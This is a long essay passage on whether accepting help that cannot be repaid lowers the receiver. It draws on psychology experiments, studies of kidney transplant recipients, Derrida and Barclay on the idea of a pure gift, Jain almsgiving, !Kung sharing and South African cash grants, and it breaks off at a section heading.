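Psychologists began to study reactions to help systematically around 1970, and some of their early results favour Hobbes. In *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, Fisher and Nadler (1974) varied whether the other person in the experiment resembled the participant and whether that person helped them. Help from a similar person lowered participants' self-esteem and self-confidence in the situation, while help from a dissimilar person raised both.

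Fisher and Nadler suggested an explanation based on the social psychologist Leon Festinger's view that people judge their own abilities by comparing themselves with similar people. If a classmate has to help me with a problem, I learn that someone in my position could solve it and I could not, whereas I learn nothing about myself if a mathematics professor helps me.

The experiment also counts against Hobbes in one respect, because the help did not generally produce hatred. Overall, people rated a giver more favourably than someone who had not given. Receivers can think less of themselves without thinking less of the person who helped them. Similarity is also not quite what Hobbes meant by equality, since two people can be alike in many ways and still differ in rank, and someone dissimilar need not be superior.

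In a further experiment, reported in *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, Fisher and Nadler varied how much the giver had. People who got help from a giver with few resources saw themselves more positively than people who had such a partner but got no help. Help from a giver with large resources had the opposite effect, and its recipients then tended to do more to help themselves. If having more counts as being superior, this result favours Nietzsche. But a partner with more resources may still look like an equal who happens to be richer, and Hobbes would also expect that person's help to hurt. Seneca's remark about the poor man who gives gladly suggests another explanation, that help from someone with little to spare is a compliment. The kidney donor had only two kidneys, so by this reasoning her gift should raise her colleague's opinion of himself.

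Evidence about great need supports Nietzsche more, but only partly. *Material Aid And Social Attraction* (1971) describes an experiment in which people represented six imaginary countries and a seventh either gave them aid or refused it. Refusal made them like the seventh country much less, especially when they badly needed the aid. Receiving aid made them like the country only slightly more, and greater need did not increase the effect. So the receivers showed little gratitude, but no desire for revenge either.

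All three experiments are about fifty years old. They concern strangers or imaginary countries, the help was of modest importance, and the researchers measured reactions soon after it. The experiments show that who gives help can change how it feels, which is enough to make a general link between help and humiliation doubtful. But they are poor evidence about how a person feels ten years after someone has saved his life.

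### Whether the chance to repay makes a difference

In 1971, the psychologists Martin Greenberg and Solomon Shapiro tested more directly how being unable to repay help affects people's willingness to ask for it. They found that people who needed help were less willing to ask when they didn't expect to be able to return it. Greenberg and Shapiro took this as a sign that indebtedness is unpleasant and that people try to avoid it. The result fits Hobbes's picture of the desperate debtor, but it doesn't show that anyone expected to feel humiliated. People may also hesitate because they think it unfair to impose on someone they can't help in return.

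*Obligation, Donor Resources, And Reactions To Aid In Three Cultures* (Gergen, Ellsworth and colleagues, 1975) compared reactions to different terms of repayment. Players in the United States, Sweden and Japan who were losing a betting game received chips from another player, who asked for nothing back, the same number back, or repayment with interest. The Daily Texan, a student newspaper, describes what is evidently the same research. According to its summary, players liked the giver less if he expected no return than if he wanted the loan repaid. Asking for interest made him less popular with Americans and Japanese but more popular with Swedes. The Swedish result is surprising and needs a more reliable source.

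The dislike of an outright gift is easier to understand. A player who can hand back ten chips leaves the game even with the giver, but a player told to keep them can't. The obstacle here was the giver's refusal to take anything, rather than the size of the gift. A kidney donor can't ask for the kidney back, but she can let her colleague drive her to the airport. Mary Douglas similarly suggested that charitable foundations should accept something from the people they fund.

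Obligation doesn't always make people dislike a giver. Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of locus of help initiation and type of outcome*, asked people to imagine receiving help that was requested, offered or imposed. Requested help brought the strongest sense of obligation and the most liking for the helper. This counts against the view that obligation is hateful in itself, though Hobbes could answer that people imagining an ordinary favour also imagine being able to return it. Imagined help is also weaker evidence than real help, because people are not always good at predicting their own feelings.

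*The Psychological, Computational, and Neural Foundations of Indebtedness* (2024), by Xiaoxue Gao and colleagues, suggests that indebtedness has two parts, guilt and a sense of obligation. The study combined an online questionnaire of roughly 1,600 people with a laboratory game played by about fifty people at a time. In the game, each participant expected painful shocks, and a stranger could spend money to reduce them. The stranger sometimes knew that the participant could repay him and sometimes knew that the participant could not. Participants felt guilty about what he had given up for them when they thought he had acted out of care, and obliged to repay him when they thought he wanted something back. Both feelings led them to return money.

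If this is right, people still feel indebted when they can't repay a gift, but the feeling is different. The man who received his colleague's kidney is unlikely to think she wants one in return, so he should feel little pressure from her expectations. He may feel a lot of guilt, because helping him left her with a scar and only one kidney. This kind of guilt is concern for her, and a person can feel it without thinking less of himself.

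It is uncertain how well laboratory results like these will hold up. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno found that people who had received help were more willing to help in return, and that gratitude explained the difference. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* reports an attempt to replicate the experiment that also measured indebtedness. This time, receiving help did not make people more likely to reciprocate, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with reciprocal behaviour. Most of the experiments from the 1970s rest on a single small or moderate sample, so they deserve at least as much caution.

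### Support that the receiver does not notice

If being helped hurts because the receiver knows about it, help that he doesn't notice should be better. In 2000 Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler concluded that the best emotional support was "invisible". They had studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar examination, which American law graduates must pass to practise. Both partners kept diaries. Examinees who noticed emotional support on one day tended to be more anxious and depressed the next. But after adjusting for the support that examinees noticed, the researchers found that examinees tended to be less depressed when their partners reported giving support.

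Bolger helped run a later study of the same kind, which did not confirm the finding. *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, 2009) analysed the diaries of 312 examinees, more than three times as many as before. When partners reported giving emotional support, examinees tended to be in worse moods, whether or not they had noticed any support. The differences were small. Examinees' depressed mood was about 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, the morning after their partners reported giving such support. On days when examinees did notice support, they felt slightly less angry and more energetic that evening. Their anger and fatigue were lower still if they had also supported their partners that day.

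That last result fits the idea that people accept help more easily when they can also give it. The help was everyday comfort, which nobody would try to repay exactly. But the findings are correlations among volunteers who were probably happier with their relationships than most couples. The researchers asked about anger, anxiety, fatigue, depression and vigour, and a person can be tired and anxious before an examination without feeling humiliated.

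Bolger and David Amarel came closer to measuring humiliation in 2007. Shrout and colleagues describe the pair's three experiments, in which students were told they would have to give an impromptu speech that others would evaluate. In two of the experiments, a fellow student secretly working for the researchers gave them practical advice, and in the third they heard reassuring comments. Some students received the help openly, and others received it in a form they wouldn't recognize as help. Open help left students more distressed than unnoticed help or no help. There was considerable evidence that open help distressed them by suggesting they couldn't cope, but no evidence that they felt worse because they compared themselves with the helper.

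These results count against Fisher and Nadler's explanation of their findings, though not against the findings themselves. Hobbes's remark about alms fits the results better. Unsolicited advice, like a small coin, implies that the recipient needs small helps. A life-saving operation usually doesn't, because kidney failure doesn't show that a man is incompetent and nobody expects him to cure it himself. The donor is more likely to humiliate him by asking each morning whether he has taken his tablets than by giving him the kidney.

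Whether support suits people may matter more than whether they notice it. Maisel and Gable (2009) followed 67 couples who lived together and recorded their support each day. Both noticed and unnoticed support were associated with less sadness and anxiety and a better relationship, but only when the support was responsive, meaning roughly that it met the receiver's needs and showed understanding. This is close to Emerson's complaint about gifts from people who do not know his spirit. The sample was small, and happier couples may judge each other's help more kindly.

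### Transplant recipients and the "tyranny of the gift"

A donated organ is a better test than advice about a speech, because the receiver can't repay it. The American sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey spent more than twenty years observing transplant units and talking to patients, donors and staff. In *Spare Parts* (1992) they wrote about "the tyranny of the gift". They argued that an organ has no physical or symbolic equivalent, so the giver, the receiver and their families may be caught in a "creditor-debtor vise". Some donors took a possessive interest in the recipient's health and private life, and some recipients found it hard to keep their independence. Transplant teams were at first fairly open about the identity of dead donors, but they later began to conceal it, partly because some families sought a closeness with the recipient that both sides could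 find painful.

Fox and Swazey's work is the best support for the view that unrepayable benefits burden people. It rests on long and close observation of real patients, which no laboratory experiment can match. But such observation can't establish how common this burden was. The early patients were also very ill, and many died, so their families lived under a strain that had nothing to do with feeling indebted.

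The "tyranny" also covers several different things. A mother who gives her son a kidney and then tells him what to eat is interfering with him, and she could do so just as easily if he had once given her part of his liver. A recipient who worries that his sister will have trouble with her remaining kidney is anxious for her. Only a recipient who feels lowered because he can't make an equal return supports the defender of the fourth step, and the phrase doesn't distinguish him from the others.

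Later interviews with living donors and their relatives are more encouraging. For a British study published in 2008, Paul Gill and Lesley Lowes interviewed kidney donors and recipients from eleven families before the transplant and twice in the months after it. Recipients found the offer hard to accept, mainly because they feared for the donor's health. Most donors had decided quickly and told the recipients that they wanted to donate. After the transplants, the recipients were deeply grateful, and the donors took great satisfaction in seeing them well. The gift did not generally damage their relationships.

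Hobbes thought that a man who receives a benefit he can't repay counterfeits love for his creditor, so his claim is hard to refute by asking recipients how they feel. But he also said that such a man avoids his creditor, and relatives who had given a kidney would probably notice if the recipient avoided them. The eleven families are therefore some evidence against him, though they were few and the researchers followed them for less than a year. Emerson would also say that close relatives like these can receive anything from one another, and colleagues might find it harder to accept such a gift.

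A recipient whose donor has died has nobody to reassure him in this way. He may feel guilty that he was hoping for an organ while another family was hoping for a recovery, even though his hopes did not cause the death. In *The Fallacy of the "Gift of Life"* (1999), Laura Siminoff and Kata Chillag blamed some recipients' distress on the language that hospitals and donation campaigns use. A patient who constantly hears about the gift of life may conclude that he must be worthy of it, and may hesitate to tell anyone that he is miserable or finds the drugs hard to bear. If they are right, part of the burden comes from being told to feel indebted, and doctors could reduce it by changing how they talk about donation.

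### When help humiliates

A giver can humiliate someone deliberately, as Caligula did when he put out his foot for the old senator to kiss, meaning to make him feel his position. For givers who mean well, the best evidence concerns help that implies the receiver can't cope. Bolger and Amarel randomly assigned people to conditions, found the same pattern in all three experiments and saw signs of the mechanism. However, their participants were students helped by strangers, and the larger diary study found that the support people noticed from their partners often did no harm.

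The evidence that help from similar people lowers self-esteem is weaker, because it is old and the proposed explanation did badly in later experiments. There is even less evidence about help from richer people, and Hobbes and Nietzsche would both claim the result as support for their views. Moderate evidence from Greenberg and Shapiro, three countries and couples' diaries suggests that people dislike being unable to reciprocate. But most of it concerns whom people like or whether they will ask for help, which is only indirect evidence of what they think of themselves. It is plausible that unresponsive support does people no good, and Maisel and Gable's findings are consistent with this, but correlations in 67 couples can't establish it.

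The evidence is weakest for the condition the fourth step needs, that people feel lowered because they can't make an equal return. Most of the experiments used help small enough to return, and varied who gave it, how openly, or whether the giver would accept anything back. The transplant studies concern benefits that nobody could match, but they don't compare recipients with similar patients who were able to repay. In these studies, some recipients felt trapped by the same unrepayable benefit and others did not. A defender of the fourth step would have to say that recipients who don't feel trapped have failed to notice their own inferiority, and could then no longer use how recipients feel as evidence of that inferiority.

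## Whether a gift can ask for nothing back

A kidney donor may tell the colleague who received her kidney that he owes her nothing. If saying so made it true, the argument from debt to deference would fail at its first step, the claim that accepting a benefit puts the receiver in debt. She has no right to a return whatever she says, but he may still feel obliged to make one. Some philosophers and theologians therefore say that a true gift must bring the giver nothing and leave the receiver owing nothing. Jacques Derrida accepted this standard and argued that no gift could meet it if anyone recognised it as a gift.

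### Derrida's argument

Derrida (1992), in *Given Time*, starts from what he takes everybody to mean by giving, namely that someone intends to give something to someone else. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A gift needs a giver who means to give and another person who receives.
2. If the receiver gives something back, or owes something back, there was no gift.
3. A receiver who recognises a gift as a gift has already given something back, because his recognition is a symbolic equivalent of the thing.
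4. A giver who knows that she is giving has already paid herself, because she sees that she is generous and approves.
5. So a gift that either of them recognises is no longer a gift.

The intention that makes something a gift is thus enough to spoil it. Derrida thinks that a thank-you letter is a kind of payment, but also that the damage happens before the receiver feels any gratitude, as soon as he recognises the gift as a gift. Refusing it doesn't help, since he has to recognise it in order to refuse it. Giving anonymously doesn't help either. The donor would get no thanks from the recipient, but she would still know what she had done and could think well of herself for it.

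Derrida concludes that the giver and the recipient would both have to forget the gift immediately. Repressing the memory wouldn't be enough, because a repressed memory survives in the unconscious and can still make a person act as if he were in debt. Derrida calls the gift "the impossible", meaning something people can think about and want although it never appears to them, but he doesn't conclude that talk of gifts is meaningless.

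Derrida's argument is hard to use in defence of the view that receivers owe deference, even though it implies that the donor can't free her colleague from debt by telling him to forget it. Derrida says that recognition gives back an *equivalent*. If it does, the man repaid his colleague as soon as he understood what she had done, and it is false that some benefits can never be repaid with something of equal worth. Seneca reached a similar result when he said that glad acceptance repays a benefit. If recognition is worth much less than a kidney, most of her gift remains unreturned, and it is hard to see why so small a return should cancel all of it. Derrida can answer that the size of the return is irrelevant because a gift allows none at all, but his argument then depends on whether that claim is true.

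### Whether every return spoils a gift

One reason to think a gift must ask for nothing back is that it might otherwise be a disguised bargain. First Things' *Derrida on Gift* quotes the English theologian John Milbank, who describes a view common among recent ethical thinkers, that a gift which expects a counter-gift is really a hidden contract governed by self-interest. Some gifts are like this. If the donor gave her colleague a kidney so that he would vote for her budget, she was bargaining. But if she wanted him to live, and is delighted when he recovers, her delight is no evidence that she gave the kidney in order to feel it, because she would hardly be delighted unless she already cared about him. Her good opinion of herself is no evidence of a selfish motive either, since it is accurate only if she acted from goodwill.

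In *The World of the Gift*, the sociologists Godbout and Caillé (1998) notice something similar in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, a 1936 manual for people who wanted to succeed in business. Carnegie promised readers that taking an interest in others would benefit them, but warned that this works only if the interest is sincere. A merchant who follows this advice can profit from his kindness, but he needs a reason other than profit to be kind.

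In a note, Derrida considers real kidney donors, using cases from Lewis Hyde's book *The Gift*. A son who gave his mother a kidney wanted no gratitude, because she had borne him. Another donor insisted that his brother should feel neither indebted nor grateful. Derrida replies that such gifts still aren't unconditional, since they depend on a family tie. The son's case gives him some support, because the son talks as though he were giving something back. The other case doesn't support him, because a man who would give a kidney only to his brother has a condition for giving but imposes none on his brother, who can take the kidney and never visit him again.

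Milbank goes further and defends the return. In *Can a Gift Be Given?* (1995), he argues that the Christian ideal is a purified form of continuing gift exchange rather than a one-way gift. A contract fixes what each side will get and when, whereas a return gift comes after a delay and differs from what the other person gave. *The Time of a Gift* (2004) makes a related objection, that Derrida imagines the gift coming back at once and so forgets the delay, which ensures that what returns has changed. This is embarrassing for Derrida because his best-known idea, *différance*, is about this kind of delay and difference.

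Suppose the man who received the kidney becomes, over the years, a loyal friend to his colleague. Derrida would have to say that the friendship is a return and so undoes the gift. Milbank can reply that a definition is bad if it makes a gift fail whenever it leads to friendship, and he seems right. But his own ideal suits some recipients badly. An essay in the magazine Comment argues in the same spirit that generosity must be mutually sustained. A patient who wants a kidney but not a lifelong bond with his donor may find this more alarming than Derrida's view. A patient too ill to do much for anyone may also wonder what he is supposed to contribute.

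Whether a return matters may depend on what the gift is for. In "Derrida", the opening chapter of *The Philosophers' Gift*, the French philosopher Marcel Hénaff examines Derrida's exclusion of reciprocity. He goes on to describe ceremonial gifts as a means of alliance and recognition. When two clans exchange feasts, each publicly acknowledges the other as a partner, and a feast that is not returned has failed. Hénaff separates such gifts from gifts of aid, which are meant to meet a need. Giving blankets to flood victims succeeds if it keeps them warm. On this view, Derrida is wrong to think that a return ruins a ceremonial gift, since the giver was asking for one. A gift of aid does not need a return, although nothing forbids it.

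The Kwakiutl chief lost face over a copper because he failed to answer a ceremonial challenge, whereas a donated kidney is aid. But many gifts are both aid and ceremony. The donor's kidney met her colleague's medical need and also showed him that he mattered to her, so she would have felt snubbed if he had sent someone to collect it without a word to her. Aid becomes harder to accept when the giver also wants it to serve as a ceremony, as when a charity hands out food in front of cameras.

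### Six ways for a gift to be perfect

Scholars disagree about when the belief that a true gift has no strings arose. *Ce que donner veut dire* (1993), by M.A.U.S.S., a French group that develops Mauss's ideas, traces it to two thousand years of Christian teaching about God's freely given love. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology says that the individual gift with no strings attached emerged in the modern West, along with individualism and the market economy. *Paul and the Gift* (2015), by the British New Testament scholar John Barclay, casts doubt on the earlier date, at least for the apostle Paul. Barclay found that theologians who all called God's grace free meant different things. He lists six ways in which people "perfect" the idea of a gift, or take it to an extreme, and the kidney has some of these properties but not others.

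| Property | What it means | Whether the kidney has it |
|---|---|---|
| Superabundance | The gift is very large or lasting | Yes |
| Singularity | The giver shows nothing but goodwill | No, if she also competes with him for promotion |
| Priority | The giver acts before the receiver does anything | Yes, if he had neither asked her nor helped her before |
| Incongruity | The giver disregards whether the receiver is worthy | No, if she chose him because she admires him |
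| Efficacy | The gift achieves what the giver intended | Yes, while the kidney works |
| Non-circularity | The gift escapes any cycle of return | No, if she hopes he will be a friend to her |

A gift can have some of these properties without the others. Augustine and Pelagius quarrelled about grace in the fifth century, and on Barclay's account both believed that God gives lavishly and gives first, but they disagreed about whether he gives to the unworthy. Paul, as Barclay reads him, insisted that God gave Christ to the unworthy, but also expected those who received this gift to live differently. Barclay therefore calls the gift unconditioned, because nobody had to qualify for it, but not unconditional, because it comes with expectations. Similarly, a school can admit a pupil without a test and still expect her to work.

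Derrida defined a gift by only one of these properties, the absence of any return. Other writers infer one property from another without noticing. If a preacher tells his congregation that they did nothing to deserve a blessing, it does not follow that they owe nothing for it. Someone who argues for deference makes the opposite mistake when he infers that the receiver must owe a return because the gift was large or the giver acted first. Neither fact shows that the giver expects a return or that the receiver should make one, and those two questions are also separate from each other.

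### Alms for people who may not say thank you

The food that lay Jains in India give to their monks and nuns may be the nearest thing to a gift without return. Laidlaw (2000), in *A free gift makes no friends*, studied this practice among the Shvetambar Jains, one of the religion's two main branches, and describes it as an institution built on the idea of the free gift, which north Indian languages call *dan*. Jain monks and nuns own nothing and may not cook, so they depend on alms every day. JAINpedia's *Giving alms* explains that a common word for the alms round, *gocari*, means "going like a cow", because a monk takes a little food at each house as a cow grazes in different parts of a field. No single household gives him enough to become his patron.

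A Jain renouncer does not thank the householder who gives him food. According to HereNow4U's text of *Absent Lord*, the anthropologist Lawrence Babb's study of Jain worship, he says "dharm labh", which expresses the idea that the benefit of religion will go to the giver. He is reluctant to take food because accepting it compromises his asceticism. Householders most want to give to the ascetic who is least willing to accept. Johnson and Bhargav, in *Harmless Soul*, quote an old monastic rule that a monk should refuse food if he learns that someone prepared it to acquire merit. They also cite a scholar who thought that monastic discipline made it difficult, if not impossible, for a community of monks to form special links with any community of householders.

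Derrida would say that the householder who expects religious merit has received something in return. She does expect it, whatever the monastic rule says, but the merit doesn't come from the monk. He owes her nothing, and she can't call on him for a favour next year. Derrida treats a good that comes to the giver and a debt that falls on the receiver together, but this case separates them. The first step of the argument from debt to deference is about the receiver's debt, and the monk accepts benefits every day without incurring one.

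The monks are also poor examples of people lowered by gifts they don't return. They live entirely on gifts, and lay Jains revere them. Love of All Wisdom's *Poisonous Buddhist gifts* (2012) quotes the scholar Maria Heim, who finds no ambivalence about the status of Jain and Buddhist renouncers as receivers, because they stand outside worldly exchange. Some Hindu priests also accept *dan*. According to HereNow4U, the anthropologist Jonathan Parry found that these priests are said to absorb their patrons' sins with the gifts, which makes them "sewers" liable to leprosy and a horrible death. They would avoid the gifts if they didn't depend on them for a living. Neither the priests nor the monks repay their givers, so people must regard them differently for some other reason, such as what they believe the gifts carry.

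This freedom requires Jain monks to give up close relationships. If the man with the kidney lived by the monks' rules, he would accept the organ without thanks, take care not to become attached to his colleague and avoid doing anything for her in particular. He would owe her nothing, but she would lose a friend. A monk has already renounced such friendships, along with his family, but few other people want to. Even the monks may not have left exchange behind entirely. *The Gift of Food to a Wandering Cow* (1999) treats Jain renunciation as a social practice and examines the continuing transactions between renouncers and laity. The two accounts are compatible if lay people as a group feed the monks and get religious guidance from them, while no monk owes a particular cook for his dinner.

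### Families who do not want to settle

Godbout thinks the pure gift is a poor ideal, and quotes the Italian theologian Sequeri, who calls it a myth by which the giver confirms his own self-sufficiency. In *Is Homo Donator a Homo Moralis?*, Godbout also rejects the opposite view, that gifts must balance in the long run. He argues that people in good families have a "positive debt", which arises from a gift made in the right spirit and which nobody wants to pay off. First Things' *Debts and debtlessness* quotes him explaining that each person in such a debt believes he owes the others a great deal.

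Godbout (2000), in *Le don, la dette et l'identité*, bases his account on research he did in Quebec with the sociologist Johanne Charbonneau and others. Charbonneau (1996), in *Le côté sombre du don dans la parenté*, draws on interviews with 41 people from seven family networks around Montreal and Quebec City. She describes a situation in which each person feels they have received more from the family than they contributed. Seven family networks is a small sample, and people may be reluctant to tell a sociologist that their relatives are in their debt.

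Two members of a family can both be right that they got more than they gave, even though whatever one receives the other has given, because a favour can save the receiver more time than it takes the giver. Suppose that each favour takes the giver an hour and saves the receiver four. If a brother and sister do each other one favour, each has spent one hour and gained four. If she does him three favours for every one of his, she has spent three hours and still gained four. At five favours to one, she has spent five hours and gained four, while he has spent one and gained twenty, so only he got more than he gave. On these figures, mutual indebtedness can rest on accurate beliefs as long as each does less than four times as many favours as the other.

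Beyond that point the person who gives more can still feel indebted, but only by miscounting or by counting other things, such as the pleasure of watching a child grow up. Some people do count other things. The volunteers and other givers to strangers whom Godbout and Caillé met denied that they were making a sacrifice and stressed how much they received. But those volunteers could stop whenever they liked, and the ones who got little out of it had perhaps already stopped. A daughter who nurses her father for ten years because nobody else will may see it differently. If her brothers keep saying how much everyone in the family owes to everyone else, they are describing obligations that she has mostly met herself.

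Charbonneau studied critical periods in family life because calculation or excess may overwhelm the spirit of giving at such times. A long illness can bring both, as when a sister gives up her job to care for her brother and the other relatives start to work out who has done what. One of Godbout's interviewees, when told that he had received a great deal from his elder sister, answered at once, "I didn't receive, I took." Godbout uses the remark to show that a tally of goods leaves out what people meant by handing them over. It also shows that a lopsided relationship can look generous to outsiders when one of the people in it knows that it isn't.

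Godbout says that most people live in a state of positive debt only rarely, or never exclusively, and his model of someone who does is Francis of Assisi. He also thinks that positive debt lets people accept a basic asymmetry, which is true of the receiver. The man with the kidney can believe that he owes his colleague a great deal and be content to go on owing it, however little he does for her. The mutual part is more fragile, because if the giver needs nothing, whatever comes back is worth little to her, and she is probably being polite when she says that she is the one in debt. He may see through this and feel patronised. She would do better to tell him that he has given her much less than she gave him and that she does not want to be repaid. Their debt would then no longer be mutual, but he could live with it comfortably as long as she meant what she said and did not use the kidney to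 get her way.

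## Sharing as an alternative to giving

The man who received his colleague's kidney can be comfortable with what he owes only if his colleague behaves well about it. A partner who draws her share of a firm's profits doesn't depend on anyone's tact, however large the sum. If other large one-way transfers are shares too, people can receive a great deal and return nothing without starting to defer to anyone. Anthropologists have found many of their best examples of such sharing among people who live, or until recently lived, by hunting and gathering.

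### Asking for a share

Anthropologists long treated sharing as a kind of gift exchange in which the return was slow or vague. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, argued that it is a separate practice with the opposite effect. Widlok (2021), in *Sharing*, explains that a gift can win the giver status and followers, whereas sharing makes it hard to accumulate either. Peterson (1993), in *Demand Sharing*, added that although foragers value generosity, they often share because somebody demands it rather than by offering. Someone who wants food or tobacco asks for it, hints or just takes it. The holder finds it hard to say no, and nobody keeps track of a return.

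An earlier article, also titled *Sharing* (Widlok 2013), describes examples of this among Hai//om people in northern Namibia. A man called Davib received three onions, and another man grabbed one and walked off. Davib told him to bring it back, the other man said he needed it for a sauce, and Davib gave up. On another occasion, a woman visiting a neighbour's fire remarked several times that she was hungry and would have to go home and stay hungry. Nobody fed her, and she left. A little later another visitor loudly demanded food and took some from a plate.

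Holders can therefore refuse, or at least ignore a hint. They can also hide what they have. Widlok, in *Hide and Seek a Share*, discusses the "two pouches syndrome", in which a smoker hides a second pouch of tobacco from people who might ask for some.

People can demand a share of something that belongs to someone else. The anthropologist Fred Myers found that the Pintupi of Australia had quite specific property rights in the fruit and small game they brought back to camp. Widlok reports that other people had a right to ask for some, and that a holder who visibly had enough found it morally difficult to refuse. This claim is weaker than the partner's claim to her profits, which she can take to court, but it is strong enough to keep the receiver out of debt. He got what anyone there could expect to get, and he would have to meet the same demand if he were the one with the tobacco.

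Sharing may bring the provider a hidden return. The science writer Matt Ridley compared a hunter who shares his meat to a commodities broker, since the hunter may gain prestige, the favour of women or help on days when he kills nothing. Widlok answers that most sharing involves everyday items and gathered food, not huge quantities of meat, and that many customs play down the provider's part. Sharing does make everyone safer where lucky hunters have to share with unlucky ones. But it then works like insurance, which doesn't put the recipient in debt, just as a man whose house burns down owes nothing to the other policyholders. Researchers who worked with Inuit communities also found that sharing often failed to even out, so some people regularly received more than they provided. Others expected them to share whenever they could, but not to make up the difference.

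### The ox and the insults

Even where nobody keeps accounts, a good hunter who repeatedly feeds people might expect them to listen to him in return. Lee (1969), in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, discovered by accident how one community of !Kung (who call themselves Ju/'hoansi) dealt with this. While living with them, he refused to share his food because he was studying how they found theirs. They rarely had a day's food in hand, and they thought him a miser for keeping two months' supply of tins. To thank them for their help, he bought the biggest ox he could find for their Christmas feast. It cost £20 and weighed about 1,200 pounds, enough by his calculation to give 150 guests at least four pounds of meat each.

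For days people told Lee that the ox was a bag of bones. One woman asked whether he expected them to eat the horns. An old man, who had once speared somebody to death, warned that the guests would fight over so little meat. Lee looked for a second animal but couldn't find one. By Christmas morning he wanted to go into the bush with his wife and miss the feast. Then a man cut into the ox's breast and exposed two inches of fat. Lee protested that the animal was full of fat, and the man replied that it was thin, sick and dead. Everyone except Lee burst out laughing. The eating and dancing lasted two days and nights, and nobody fought or went home hungry.

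When Lee asked about the joke, he learned that the !Kung treated each other's kills the same way. A successful hunter sits down quietly and waits for someone to ask what he saw. He says he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or perhaps one little animal. The men who go with him to fetch the meat complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones, and he has to agree. Tomazo, a fine hunter himself, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants. The others call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

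This custom keeps generosity from turning into rank. A generous man gains standing when he takes credit for what he gave and other people grant it to him, which is why the host of a potlatch invited witnesses. Among the !Kung, the hunter has to disclaim the credit and the receivers refuse to grant it. They all know that the meat is good, but if the hunter later tries to give orders, he can't appeal to a benefit that he and everyone else have publicly called worthless. Other customs spread the credit among more people. Widlok cites Lorna Marshall's finding that !Kung men swapped arrows before a hunt, so that the man who had made an arrow also had a part in the kill. In many foraging societies someone other than the hunter divides the meat, and children often carry the portions round.

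Lee's evidence doesn't support the more cynical lesson he drew, that no act is totally generous and all acts contain some calculation. The !Kung would have insulted the ox even if Lee had bought it out of pure kindness, since they insulted every hunter. Tomazo was worried about what success does to a person and said nothing about hidden motives.

Lee saw his own position more clearly. He was the only source of tobacco for a very long way, and he sometimes cut people off for a few days when they wouldn't cooperate. Their insults could embarrass him, but they didn't take away his control of the tobacco. So belittling a gift can stop the giver from gaining rank through gratitude, but it does little to limit the giver's power to withdraw what people have come to rely on.

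It is also hard to know how much the insults achieve. Tomazo told Lee what they were for, but that doesn't prove they work, and the !Kung had many other habits that kept people equal. Sharing doesn't always keep people equal. According to Widlok, researchers have found that in the mixed economy of present-day Canadian Inuit, some sharing has turned into public displays of generosity, which create obligations and support inequality.

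### The forest as a parent

People would find it easier to belittle a hunter if they thought the meat was never really his. In *Feeding Nayaka children and English readers*, Bird-David looks back on her influential 1990 article "The Giving Environment", which compared the Nayaka, a few thousand people in South India, with their neighbours the Betta Kurumba. The Betta Kurumba grew crops and thought their surroundings would provide for them in return for labour and proper conduct. The Nayaka gathered food and, in Bird-David's summary, saw the forest as a parent who feeds its children unconditionally.

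The pharaoh's subjects could conclude that they owed him their labour in return for life. The Nayaka idea implies no such debt, since children don't owe a parent for meals given unconditionally. A ruler could exploit this idea only by persuading people that he spoke for the forest. Hoyte and Mangombe (2025) note that many other hunter-gatherers reject reciprocity in favour of unconditional sharing with each other and with their environment, though researchers have neglected the question in Central Africa.

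Bird-David thinks some of her English-speaking students misread the Nayaka when they imagined a tender, nurturing forest, because that image assumes that adults give food and children merely receive it. Nayaka babies rode on their mothers' hips and suckled more or less when they liked, and toddlers helped themselves from a pot on a low hearth. She also reports a comparison by Barry Hewlett, who recorded whether the baby took the breast or the mother offered it. Babies took it 58 per cent of the time among the Aka, who are foragers in Central Africa, and 2 per cent of the time among the Ngandu, who farm nearby, partly because Ngandu mothers carried their babies on their backs.

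On this view, a Nayaka child doesn't incur a debt by eating. He takes his share of what the household has, and will feed others when he can. Ernest Thompson Seton's father billed him for the cost of his childhood, but a father would struggle to draw up such a bill if he neither served his son's meals nor noticed them. Still, someone had to find the food. Even if it was the child's share, he may have reason to be grateful to a mother who walked all day to get it when she was ill. The idea of a share is most useful as a reason to reject the thought that he must repay her.

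### Social insurance and cash grants

Mauss makes a related argument about industrial workers in the moral conclusions of *The Gift*. He says that a worker has given his life and labour both to the community and to his employers, and that wages alone do not settle what they owe him. The state, on behalf of the community, therefore owes him some security against unemployment, sickness, old age and death, and he and his employers should help to fund it. On this account, a retired miner who draws a pension is getting something back, so he has no more reason to feel humbled than a lender has when a borrower repays her.

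An employer could reply that the wage was the agreed price of the work, so having paid it, he owes nothing more. Mauss's argument therefore requires that the worker gave something his wage did not cover, which is easier to believe of a miner whose lungs have failed at fifty than of a well-paid banker. The argument also keeps the idea of debt and only changes who owes it. If benefits are a return for work, those paid to a woman too disabled ever to have had a job still look like charity.

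This gap matters a great deal in southern Africa, where many people can't find work. Ferguson (2015), in *Give a Man a Fish*, argues that people there are beginning to claim a share of national wealth as citizens, rather than as wages or aid. According to BIEN, a basic income network, South Africa was paying grants to 30 per cent of its population by the time the book appeared, mainly to elderly and disabled people, and women and their children. Ferguson also draws on basic income experiments in Namibia and new pensions in Lesotho and Botswana, as Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (2017) describes. An essay in the art journal e-flux quotes him as saying that if people can think of these payments as "rightful shares", nobody expects a return or is in debt.

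Part of Ferguson's evidence is that South Africans collecting their grants often grumble about the long queues and small sums instead of expressing gratitude. People do behave this way when they are waiting for what is theirs, but they also grumble about charity, so the complaints alone can't prove much.

The rules for the grants fit his account less well. Shareholders get dividends whether or not they are poor, but most of these grants went to people the state judged needy or unable to work. *On the new politics of distribution*, a comment on Ferguson's work, points out that the programmes left out many unemployed young men, who were citizens too. A basic income for everyone would treat national wealth as common property, but campaigners in South Africa and Namibia had not won one when Ferguson wrote. His "rightful share" is therefore partly a description of how some people see their grants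 and partly a proposal for what they should become.

### What makes a transfer a share

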